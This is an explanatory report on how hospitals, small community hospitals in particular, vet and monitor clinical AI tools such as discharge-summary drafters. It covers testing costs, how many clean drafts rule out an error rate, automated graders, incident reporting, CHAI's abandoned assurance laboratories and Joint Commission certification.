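Executives at several other regional systems described their methods but gave no results in *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review). WakeMed in North Carolina starts with small pilots among interested clinicians and hadn't let any AI reach patients without a person in between. Valley Health System in New Jersey makes vendors complete a questionnaire on bias, retraining and hallucinations. At Mission Community Hospital in Los Angeles, the chief medical information officer traces where a tool's data came from and checks that clinicians can reject its suggestions. None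 of these accounts describes a stand-alone rural hospital.

Smaller hospitals seem to struggle most with monitoring. Troy Bannister, chief executive of the vendor Onboard AI, said in Healthcare Innovation's *AI Vendors Weigh in on Governance and Regulatory Issues* that hospitals' main objection to national guidance on AI was that they couldn't monitor every tool. Stanford HAI reports that the physician Sneha Jain is building a laboratory at Stanford that aims to make evaluation practical for hospitals with lower technology budgets.

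### What it costs to vet one tool

Good figures on the cost of testing are scarce. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) gives the best one, from an audit of two models at Stanford that predict which patients may die within a year. Doctors use the predictions to decide whom to ask about their wishes for end-of-life care. The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. At the $120 an hour that Shah and colleagues use for a physician's time, it cost about $13,800, or $6,900 per model.

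The team kept the work short by asking physicians only whether they would be surprised if each patient died within a year (two years in primary care). Physicians can answer this question much faster than they can check a discharge summary against a chart. The team also needed far fewer patients than a search for rare errors would, because it expected many of them to be at risk. It calculated that 66 would be enough on the general medical wards and 19 on the cancer wards.

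In the audit, Epic's model flagged only 20% of the patients on the general medical wards whom physicians considered at risk, while Stanford's own model flagged 69%. The comparison somewhat favours Stanford's model, because it had a lower threshold for flagging patients and physicians could already see its flags in the record. The audit's slow pace would be a bigger problem for a general model, because developers could release two or three new versions before the audit was finished.

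*Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites one report on the full cost of putting a medical imaging platform into use. The platform's four tools cost $1.7 million over five years, or $425,000 each, including labour and service fees. Testing accounted for only part of that cost. The article states that no known published analysis covered every step from evaluation to monitoring.

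Hospitals may not know their own costs either. *Paying for clinical AI* urges them to add validation, monitoring and oversight to the vendor's bill when they work out a tool's price. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, point out that many AI tools increase a hospital's technology spending without bringing in revenue. Hospitals then have to fund testing from the same limited budget as the tool.

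### How many clean drafts are enough

Suppose each draft has a probability p of containing a serious error. The chance that none of n drafts contains one is (1 − p)^n. A tester who reads n drafts and finds no serious errors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that gives this result less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

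Duke checked 187 claims and found no fabrications, but the true rate could still be as high as 3/187, or 1.6% of claims. If each summary contained 20 claims and errors were independent, at that rate more than a quarter of summaries would contain at least one fabrication. Scout's true rate may be much lower, but 187 claims aren't enough to show it.

The table applies the rule to the community hospital in the running example, which discharges 600 patients on blood thinners a year. The calculation assumes ten minutes per draft and $120 an hour.

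| Drafts read, all clean | Error rate ruled out | Physician hours | Cost | Time to see that many patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 1 in 10 | 5 | $600 | Under 3 weeks |
| 60 | Above 1 in 20 | 10 | $1,200 | 5 weeks |
| 150 | Above 1 in 50 | 25 | $3,000 | 3 months |
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 50 | $6,000 | 6 months |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 500 | $60,000 | 5 years |

The last row covers one use of one version of the model. If the hospital had five uses and the vendor changed the model four times a year, testing to the same standard would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of about five full-time physicians, and cost $1.2 million a year. Testing each of the 752 prompts saved at Duke once to that standard would take 376,000 hours.

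These figures assume that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 80%, they need to read 3,750 drafts to rule out the same rate. If they notice every error and find one, they need to read about 4,740 drafts in total.

The community hospital is limited more by its number of patients than by money. If the model changes every three months, the hospital discharges only 150 patients on blood thinners under each version, so live cases alone cannot rule out an error rate below 1 in 50. The hospital could instead run each new version on five years of old charts, but this would miss timing errors.

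If the hospital's physicians reliably corrected three wrong drafts out of four, an error rate of 1 in 250 in the drafts would mean 1 in 1,000 in what patients took home. The hospital would then only need to rule out a draft error rate above 1 in 250, which would take 750 clean drafts, or 125 hours of reading. But it would first have to measure how many errors its physicians catch, and the results at NYU Langone suggest that physicians may check a model's text less carefully.

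Larger hospitals can also afford testing more easily. Stanford estimates that ChatEHR saves $2.2 million of clinicians' time a year, assuming that 100 people a day each ask three questions and save ten minutes per question. Compared with that saving, $60,000 for a thorough check looks affordable. A hospital with ten such users a day would save about $220,000 a year, which is less than the $240,000 it would cost to check one use through four versions.

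### Ways to read fewer drafts

Hospitals can reserve the most thorough testing for the most dangerous uses. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts tools into high, medium and low risk, and gives scheduling assistants a lighter review than tools that influence treatment. If only one of the community hospital's five uses were high-risk, testing would take 2,000 hours instead of 10,000, plus time for lighter checks of the other four.

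Sorting by risk works best when each tool has a fixed task. Scout's users wrote 46,485 different prompts in 11 months, and Duke found that reviewers couldn't reliably tell from a prompt's text which phase of care it concerned. Duke therefore based its rules on how many people used a prompt, which limits how many patients a bad prompt can affect but not how badly it can harm them.

The 3,000 drafts are already a sample, so sampling is not a further way to reduce the reading. The value of a check depends on the number of records a hospital reads, not the share. Stanford checked a tenth of its ChatEHR sessions, which covered 719 summaries, while a tenth at a small hospital might cover 20.

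A hospital can read far fewer drafts if it chooses the ones most likely to contain serious errors. Suppose that 5% of patients leave hospital with a medicine on hold, as the woman with the ulcer did, and that nine in ten serious errors are in these patients' drafts. If a pharmacist reads 300 of those drafts and finds no serious error, the rate in that group is probably below 1%. Across all patients, the rate would then be below about 1 in 1,800. To show the same thing with drafts chosen at random, the pharmacist would have to read more than 5,000 without finding a serious error. This depends on the guess that nine in ten serious errors are in that group, so the hospital should also read some other patients' drafts.

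Another general model can do much of the reading. By September 2026, Duke paid an average of 25 cents in model fees for each Scout task. If grading a draft cost about the same, grading 3,000 would cost about $750.

The evidence is mixed on how well automated graders agree with clinicians. They agreed well with physicians on Epic's summaries, though the comparison covered only five, and on harmful advice when given physicians' lists to work from. In the first Nairobi study, however, a grader rated the tool too favourably. At Stanford, clinicians agreed with a model's labels for what users were asking ChatEHR to do only about 70% of the time, although sorting requests differs from finding errors.

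A high agreement rate can also mislead. If one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, a grader that approves every draft will agree with physicians 99.9% of the time and miss every serious error. The hospital needs to know what share of serious errors the grader catches.

An imperfect grader is very useful if someone has measured its error rates. Suppose it catches 80% of drafts with serious errors and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. Out of 3,000 drafts it would flag about 60, which physicians could read in ten hours, compared with 500 hours for the full set. If none of the 60 contained a serious error, the hospital could rule out a serious-error rate above 1 in 800, which is nearly as good as the result from reading all 3,000.

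Testers can measure this by planting serious errors in good drafts and counting how many the grader finds. If it finds all 30 planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 10%, by the rule of three. Testers can reuse the same 30 errors whenever the vendor changes the model or the grader.

But planted errors can only test a grader on the kinds of mistakes people have already thought of. A grader might have approved Duke's wrong dose totals, which looked right even to many human readers, and it would have kept approving them no matter how many drafts it read. A grader built on the same general model as the tool may also misread a note in the same way.

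At Duke, a model screens Scout's drafts first, and a person confirms any problem it flags before the team reports it as fact. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors the model missed. To find those, somebody also has to read some of the drafts the model approved.

Shah, whose own team uses automated checks, had doubts about using models to monitor other models. "How many more people are we going to need?" he asked KFF Health News.

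### Finding the errors that get through

Testing before launch can't catch everything, and a tool can get worse later. At the University of Pennsylvania, a model that prompts cancer doctors to discuss patients' wishes became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. By the time a routine check revealed the decline, the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation, according to Ravi Parikh, who led the study.

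Hospitals already have systems for staff to report mistakes and near misses. In March 2026 Joyce and colleagues examined why these systems may miss errors involving AI. They drew on a workshop and interviews with people from hospitals, AI companies and government, so their findings reflect the participants' experience and don't include a measured rate of missed errors.

Staff may not know that AI contributed to a piece of work, and may blame a colleague or the workflow for the AI's mistake. An AI tool can also repeat an error so consistently that nobody recognises it as one. Frequent updates can change the risks without users noticing. Near-miss reports are especially valuable because near misses happen more often than injuries and reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone.

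Joyce and colleagues recommend that each hospital keep a searchable list of its AI tools, name a person responsible for each one, and decide in advance when to switch a tool off. They also want one team to introduce a tool and a different team to oversee it, where possible. That would be hard at a hospital where one person does both jobs. They suggest that legislators consider legal protection for hospitals that share information about AI errors, which would reduce the risk that a hospital's own tests are used as evidence against it.

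Duke has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident reports. When a report carries the flag, a clinician who specialises in AI and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. They record the cause, severity and fix, even for errors that someone caught in time. A dashboard then tracks problems by tool and location. The flag adds little work for the person filing the report, and a smaller hospital could copy it even if it couldn't staff the investigation as Duke does.

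The flag only works if someone suspects that AI was involved. Suppose the woman with the ulcer calls the clinic because her printed instructions contradict what her gastroenterologist said. The nurse who answers may blame a careless resident and file an ordinary report, or not file one at all. If the hospital logs every draft, as Duke does with Scout, an investigator can check whether a model wrote the conflicting sentence. The investigator can then find other patients whose instructions came from the same prompt and version, and the hospital can call them before they take the wrong pills.

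## Shared testing: assurance laboratories, accreditation and common tools

Few hospitals could copy the programmes at Stanford and Duke, but some of that work would give the same result at any hospital. The most ambitious plan to do this shared work only once came from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates whose founders included Duke, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and the Mayo Clinic.

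### A national network of laboratories

CHAI's leaders proposed a network of independent assurance laboratories in JAMA in December 2023. They argued that hospitals with unequal resources would otherwise test to unequal standards, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands*. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reports that by 2024 the plan was for about 30 laboratories, with report cards in a public registry.

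A laboratory would run a vendor's model on data from a range of patients in its region, publish the results in a standard format like a nutrition label, and keep evaluating the model after launch. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, told Axios that the laboratories should have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendors whose models they tested (*Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*). CHAI's draft rules for the laboratories drew on ISO 17025, the usual international standard for testing laboratories, and required them to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard than having no conflict, since a laboratory could declare a stake in a vendor and still test its product.

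Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that at a meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the laboratories' main customers would be, who would pay for validation, and how poorer hospitals would see the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

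Critics objected to the people behind the plan. In June 2024 Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against handing its work to a group that gave small businesses no place in its governance, and singled out the involvement of Google and Microsoft. The venture capital firm a16z argued that large incumbents would gain control over which products reached the market. The firm invests in start-ups and had money at stake, but the concern was reasonable because some of the group's members shaping the tests also sold AI. Laboratories at academic medical centres also raised an intellectual property problem, because many of these centres build their own tools and a start-up might not want one of them examining its model.

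### What came of the plan

The network never opened. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed near the start of 2025, after conversations with hospitals. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country had told him that it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Most of that oversight happened after launch, so a laboratory that tested products before purchase would have done little to reduce it. Anderson now calls the laboratories a misstep and thinks CHAI misjudged which kind of help hospitals wanted most.

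The closest thing to a laboratory was a partnership that CHAI certified in May 2025 between the software company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse. The schools supplied patient data, and BeeKeeperAI ran vendors' models on it without either side seeing the other's secrets. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* gives the terms:

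- It covered only models for chronic heart failure at first.
- The model's developer paid, at a price that depended on the data and the complexity of the model.
- The developer decided whether to publish the results.
- It did no local validation, so a hospital that wanted a model tested on its own patients had to arrange that itself.

At launch, the partnership had no models to test and none lined up. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said that many start-ups weren't ready, and that for those already selling a product, another validation "could create waves". A company with a doubtful product therefore had good reason to avoid testing or to keep a bad result private. A hospital that found no result for a product couldn't tell whether the product had failed or had never been tested. Mount Sinai had also invested in BeeKeeperAI, though that is a smaller conflict of interest than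 investing in the models being tested.

A chart summariser would be harder to test in this way, because the records don't contain the correct summary. A laboratory could still run some useful tests, such as planting bad advice in hundreds of charts, and repeat them at little expense for each new version of the model. But the laboratory couldn't have found the "Keep taking" heading in the community hospital's prompt.

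In June 2025 CHAI added four companies that mostly sell software for tracking a hospital's AI tools, a different service from independent testing. By February 2026 it was also rebranding that scheme and had asked the companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that it and some others share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. If any of these start-ups are among the partners CHAI recommends, CHAI has a financial interest in what hospitals buy.

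The federal government had turned against the idea by then. Under President Biden, health officials promoted the laboratories, and two of them held nonvoting seats on CHAI's board until July 2024. In October 2025, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and then FDA commissioner Marty Makary wrote that CHAI was trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They said the department "will not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs" or any other regulatory model it couldn't hold accountable. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI, although Anderson said that no health care provider did. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* described the administration as believing that CHAI wanted to stifle start-ups.

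The objection was to a private group acting with the government's implied backing, so it may not apply to every outside tester. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether qualified outside bodies could run parts of its proposed assessments. Smaller efforts also continue. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for predictive AI in heart disease. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes state legislation that includes a pilot with up to five independent organisations to assess AI models. Neither effort explicitly covers the summarisers that hospitals already use.

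### The Joint Commission's guidance

CHAI's other route into hospitals was the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor. The two organisations announced a partnership in June 2025, and the Joint Commission (2025) said it would spread good practice to more than 80% of the country's health care organisations and programmes. They published their guidance that September.

Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* covers tools that write clinical documentation as well as those that diagnose, so it applies to a chart summariser whether or not it is a medical device. It has seven elements:

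1. **Policies and governance.** The hospital has a formal structure for overseeing AI, someone with suitable technical expertise to lead it, and regular reports to the board.
2. **Privacy and transparency.** It tells patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and obtains consent "where and when relevant".
3. **Data security.** It encrypts patient data and limits what vendors may do with it.
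4. **Quality monitoring.** It asks vendors how they tested a tool, then keeps checking the tool in use.
5. **Reporting.** It sends reports of AI safety events, without identifying itself, to an independent body that can warn others.
6. **Risk and bias.** It finds out whether anyone has tested the tool on the kinds of patients it treats.
7. **Training.** It teaches staff how to use each tool and what its limits are.

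The fourth element is the most relevant to testing. Hospitals should ask whether the vendor will validate the tool on a sample that represents their own setting, and should specify in the contract who will monitor it. They should also have a way to learn of model updates that call for an extra check. In the running example, such a check in the fifth month could have caught the missing warning about the blood thinner.

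The guidance doesn't set a required error rate or a number of drafts to read. It calls for more frequent checks of tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, and only periodic checks of tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks". A discharge summariser is a documentation tool, but a mistake in its draft can determine whether the woman with the ulcer takes her blood thinner. A hospital that sorted its tools by type could put this one on the lighter schedule. A better test, also in the guidance, is how close the tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performs badly.

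All of this is voluntary. Hospitals need accreditation to bill many insurers, but the Joint Commission does not require any of this for accreditation. Courts may still treat it as evidence of reasonable care.

### Certification and its first recipient

In spring 2026 CHAI published playbooks that turn the guidance into more detailed instructions. More than 100 health care organisations helped to develop them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Days later, in June, the Joint Commission opened a voluntary AI certification. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that hospitals can apply without Joint Commission accreditation and that the fee depends on an organisation's type and size.

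The certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, tool monitoring and validation, and training and transparency. It applies to the organisation, not to the products it uses. A certified hospital could therefore be using an unsafe summariser, and could get worse results from it than an uncertified hospital using the same one.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked a tool from the health system's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the data used to evaluate it and the risk rating. The assessor then asked staff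 whether they followed the tool slavishly, ignored it or had never heard of it.

This is a good way to find out whether a hospital follows its written policies. If an assessor picked the discharge tool and nobody at the hospital had evaluated it, the assessor would know within an hour. But if three physicians had read 30 drafts and liked them, the hospital could present that as evidence, and the assessor would have no fixed standard for judging it insufficient. The interviews may be the most valuable part. Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026) cites a report by the publisher and software company Wolters Kluwer in which only 27% of clinicians knew how their organisation was handling AI governance.

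Certification took Hackensack three weeks, but it had been using its own framework for four years, so a hospital starting from nothing would probably need much longer. Anderson said in August that many of CHAI's members were preparing to apply. Healthcare Dive named no other certified organisation, and one large health system's success doesn't show whether small hospitals can get certified.

URAC, a rival accreditor, has its own scheme and awarded its first three accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx in August (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). A hospital with several vendors could soon encounter several accreditations, each covering a different set of promises.

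### Whether small hospitals can comply

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, legal scholars at Harvard and Boston University, criticised the guidance in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (JAMA, December 2025). They agreed with most of its aims but thought it would be "aspirational" for many hospitals. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, they wrote, and many are in rural areas with little money. Complying would take executives who understand AI, a committee of specialists and continuous measurement of errors and bias. A small community hospital is more likely to buy an off-the-shelf tool and trust the vendor's assurances.

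They cited the 2023 survey on predictive models as evidence, although many of the hospitals that hadn't tested their models belonged to systems that could have helped them. The argument is probably stronger for general models, because testing them requires someone to read the drafts they produce.

Palmieri and colleagues also asked why thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. They pointed out that state licensing agencies check doctors' basic competence so that each hospital doesn't have to, but no such agency exists for AI. They suggested that a much better-funded FDA might save the health system money overall.

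The comparison with doctors also supports some local testing. Each hospital decides which procedures a licensed doctor may perform there, and the Joint Commission expects hospitals to review a new doctor's early work. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a central body would test the summariser and each hospital would review the first few hundred drafts it produced there. A 40-bed hospital would still find this review difficult, but much easier than doing the central testing as well.

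Two Joint Commission executives came closest to replying six months later, in Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (2026). Ken Grubbs said they had asked organisations how much work the certification would involve and had changed it in response. For example, William Walders said, they had considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but then realised that in some places the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler and sometimes draws blood. The certification had to work for a clinic in Oklahoma buying an ultrasound machine with AI in it.

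This answers the complaint about committees fairly well, but it doesn't help much with measurement, because someone must read just as many drafts to find a rare error however flexible the organisation chart is. If a certification lets each hospital decide how much to test, small hospitals will be able to get it partly because some of them will test very little. Walders also said that organisations decide for themselves which tools need oversight at all. Nobody is likely to object if they exclude the AI in a washing machine (his example), but a busy hospital might also exclude its summariser.

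### Other ways to share the work

Hospitals can share parts of the testing without a national laboratory or a certificate. The options relieve them of different tasks, and most have produced few results so far.

| Arrangement | What it takes off the hospital | What stays local | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large centre helps a small hospital | Designing tests and analysing results | Supplying charts, reading some drafts, deciding whether to switch off | Common within health systems, patchy between them |
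| A purchasing group demands test results | Bargaining with the vendor | Testing the hospital's own prompt and workflow | Mostly an idea |
| A record vendor supplies testing software | Extracting data and calculating scores | Deciding what counts as a correct answer, and acting on the result | Available for predictive models |
| A registry pools monitoring data | Comparing hospitals and spotting faults in a new version | Collecting the data, finding faults in the local setup | Running in radiology |
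| A network collects error reports | Connecting similar errors at different hospitals | Noticing and reporting them | Open to AI errors since August 2026 |

In Fierce Healthcare's *Providers, vendors building health AI have 'shared responsibility' to ensure safe adoption* (2024), Sonya Makhni of the Mayo Clinic Platform, which works with AI vendors, said hospitals often tell her that they have no data scientist to explain what to look out for. She thought that larger health systems should sometimes provide this help but that developers should do so more often. Peter Bonis of Wolters Kluwer expected the companies that sell record systems to become important gatekeepers, since they choose which other products to build in.

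Support of this kind works best inside a health system, where one team can serve every hospital. At Sanford Health, which has 48 medical centres in the Midwest, a committee vets each new AI product and a data team validates it before anyone uses it. David Newman, a senior physician there, told Axios that this takes a lot of work and would hardly be sustainable for smaller systems. National surveys are consistent with his account, as hospitals in systems report much more testing than independent ones. An independent hospital has to find a larger neighbour willing to help, which may worry about being blamed if a tool it approves later harms someone.

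**Group purchasing.** Most American hospitals already buy supplies through purchasing groups, which negotiate prices for many members. These groups could refuse to list an AI product unless its vendor supplied error rates, allowed audits and gave notice of model changes. A community hospital alone is unlikely to win those terms from its health-record vendor, but 500 hospitals together might. However, purchasing groups usually earn fees from the vendors whose products they list, so they have some reason to be lenient. The test results would also cover only the vendor's standard version, without anything a hospital had added to the prompt.

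In 2024 Epic released Seismometer, free software that helps hospitals measure predictive models against their own records and compare results between groups of patients. It can save a data analyst weeks of work. The hospital still has to choose sensible measures, since Epic's first sepsis model looked excellent or useless depending on which predictions the testers counted. To test discharge summaries, the hospital would also have to supply the correct answers.

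The American College of Radiology (ACR) offers a simpler tool. Its website lists FDA-cleared AI products and includes a calculator that predicts how a product will perform given how common a disease is among a practice's patients. Suppose a product finds 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. If one patient in ten has the disease, half of the product's alarms will be correct. If only one in 100 has it, about 8% will be correct (9 true alarms and 99 false ones in every 1,000 patients). A small practice can do this calculation in a minute without testing anything. But the calculation assumes that both 90% figures hold at the practice, which only a local test can confirm.

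Radiology has also gone furthest in pooling results. In 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched ARCH-AI, a recognition scheme for facilities that attest that they keep an inventory of their AI, test products before accepting them and monitor them afterwards. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* counted 22 health systems with 965 facilities in the scheme, though these participation figures don't show whether patients are safer. A companion registry, Assess-AI, collects data on how algorithms perform in daily use so that practices can track their performance over time.

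The ACR still considers local work necessary. Christoph Wald, who chairs its informatics commission, said in Healthcare Innovation's *American College of Radiology Develops AI Quality Assurance Program* that even an FDA-cleared product "must be tested locally". On December 2, 2026, the ACR announced a full accreditation programme that will evaluate how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI. The programme will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries's *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (2026). Evaluating AI is easier in radiology than on the wards because most radiology AI tools are used to answer one question about one kind of image.

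A registry for chart summarisers could nevertheless make up for the small number of patients at each community hospital. Between model updates, the hospital in the running example has only about 150 drafts to read for patients on blood thinners. If 20 such hospitals use the same version, pool their results and find no serious error, they have 3,000 drafts and can rule out an average serious-error rate above 1 in 1,000, at a cost of about $3,000 per hospital.

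Pooling results works well for detecting faults that come with the model. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 everywhere. One hospital reading 150 drafts has a 47% chance of seeing no errors. If the 20 hospitals each read that many and pool their results, they would expect to see about 15 errors instead of three, an increase that somebody would notice.

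Pooling works less well for faults that a hospital has introduced itself. If 20 hospitals each check 150 drafts, and one hospital's prompt causes errors in 1% of its drafts while the others have almost none, the pool would contain one or two errors among 3,000 drafts and would look reassuring. The hospital with the faulty prompt would also have about a 22% chance of finding no errors in its own 150 drafts. The registry would therefore need to record each hospital's prompt and model version, and the hospitals would have to agree on what counts as a serious error.

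CHAI also plans a public registry for its model cards, which it previewed in June 2025. CHAI's slides list 36 health systems and AI companies as supporters. A collection of cards could save hospitals from asking vendors the same questions hundreds of times, but it would not reveal that a model had started to omit warnings after an update.

ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates hazards in medical technology, asked health systems in August 2026 to report AI errors and malfunctions to it. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes this as an expansion of ECRI's existing problem-reporting network. The FDA's database doesn't cover summarisers that aren't medical devices, so ECRI could fill that gap. If a pharmacist in Ohio and a nurse in Texas each reported an AI-drafted discharge summary that restarted a paused blood thinner, ECRI could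 see that both hospitals used the same product and warn others using it.
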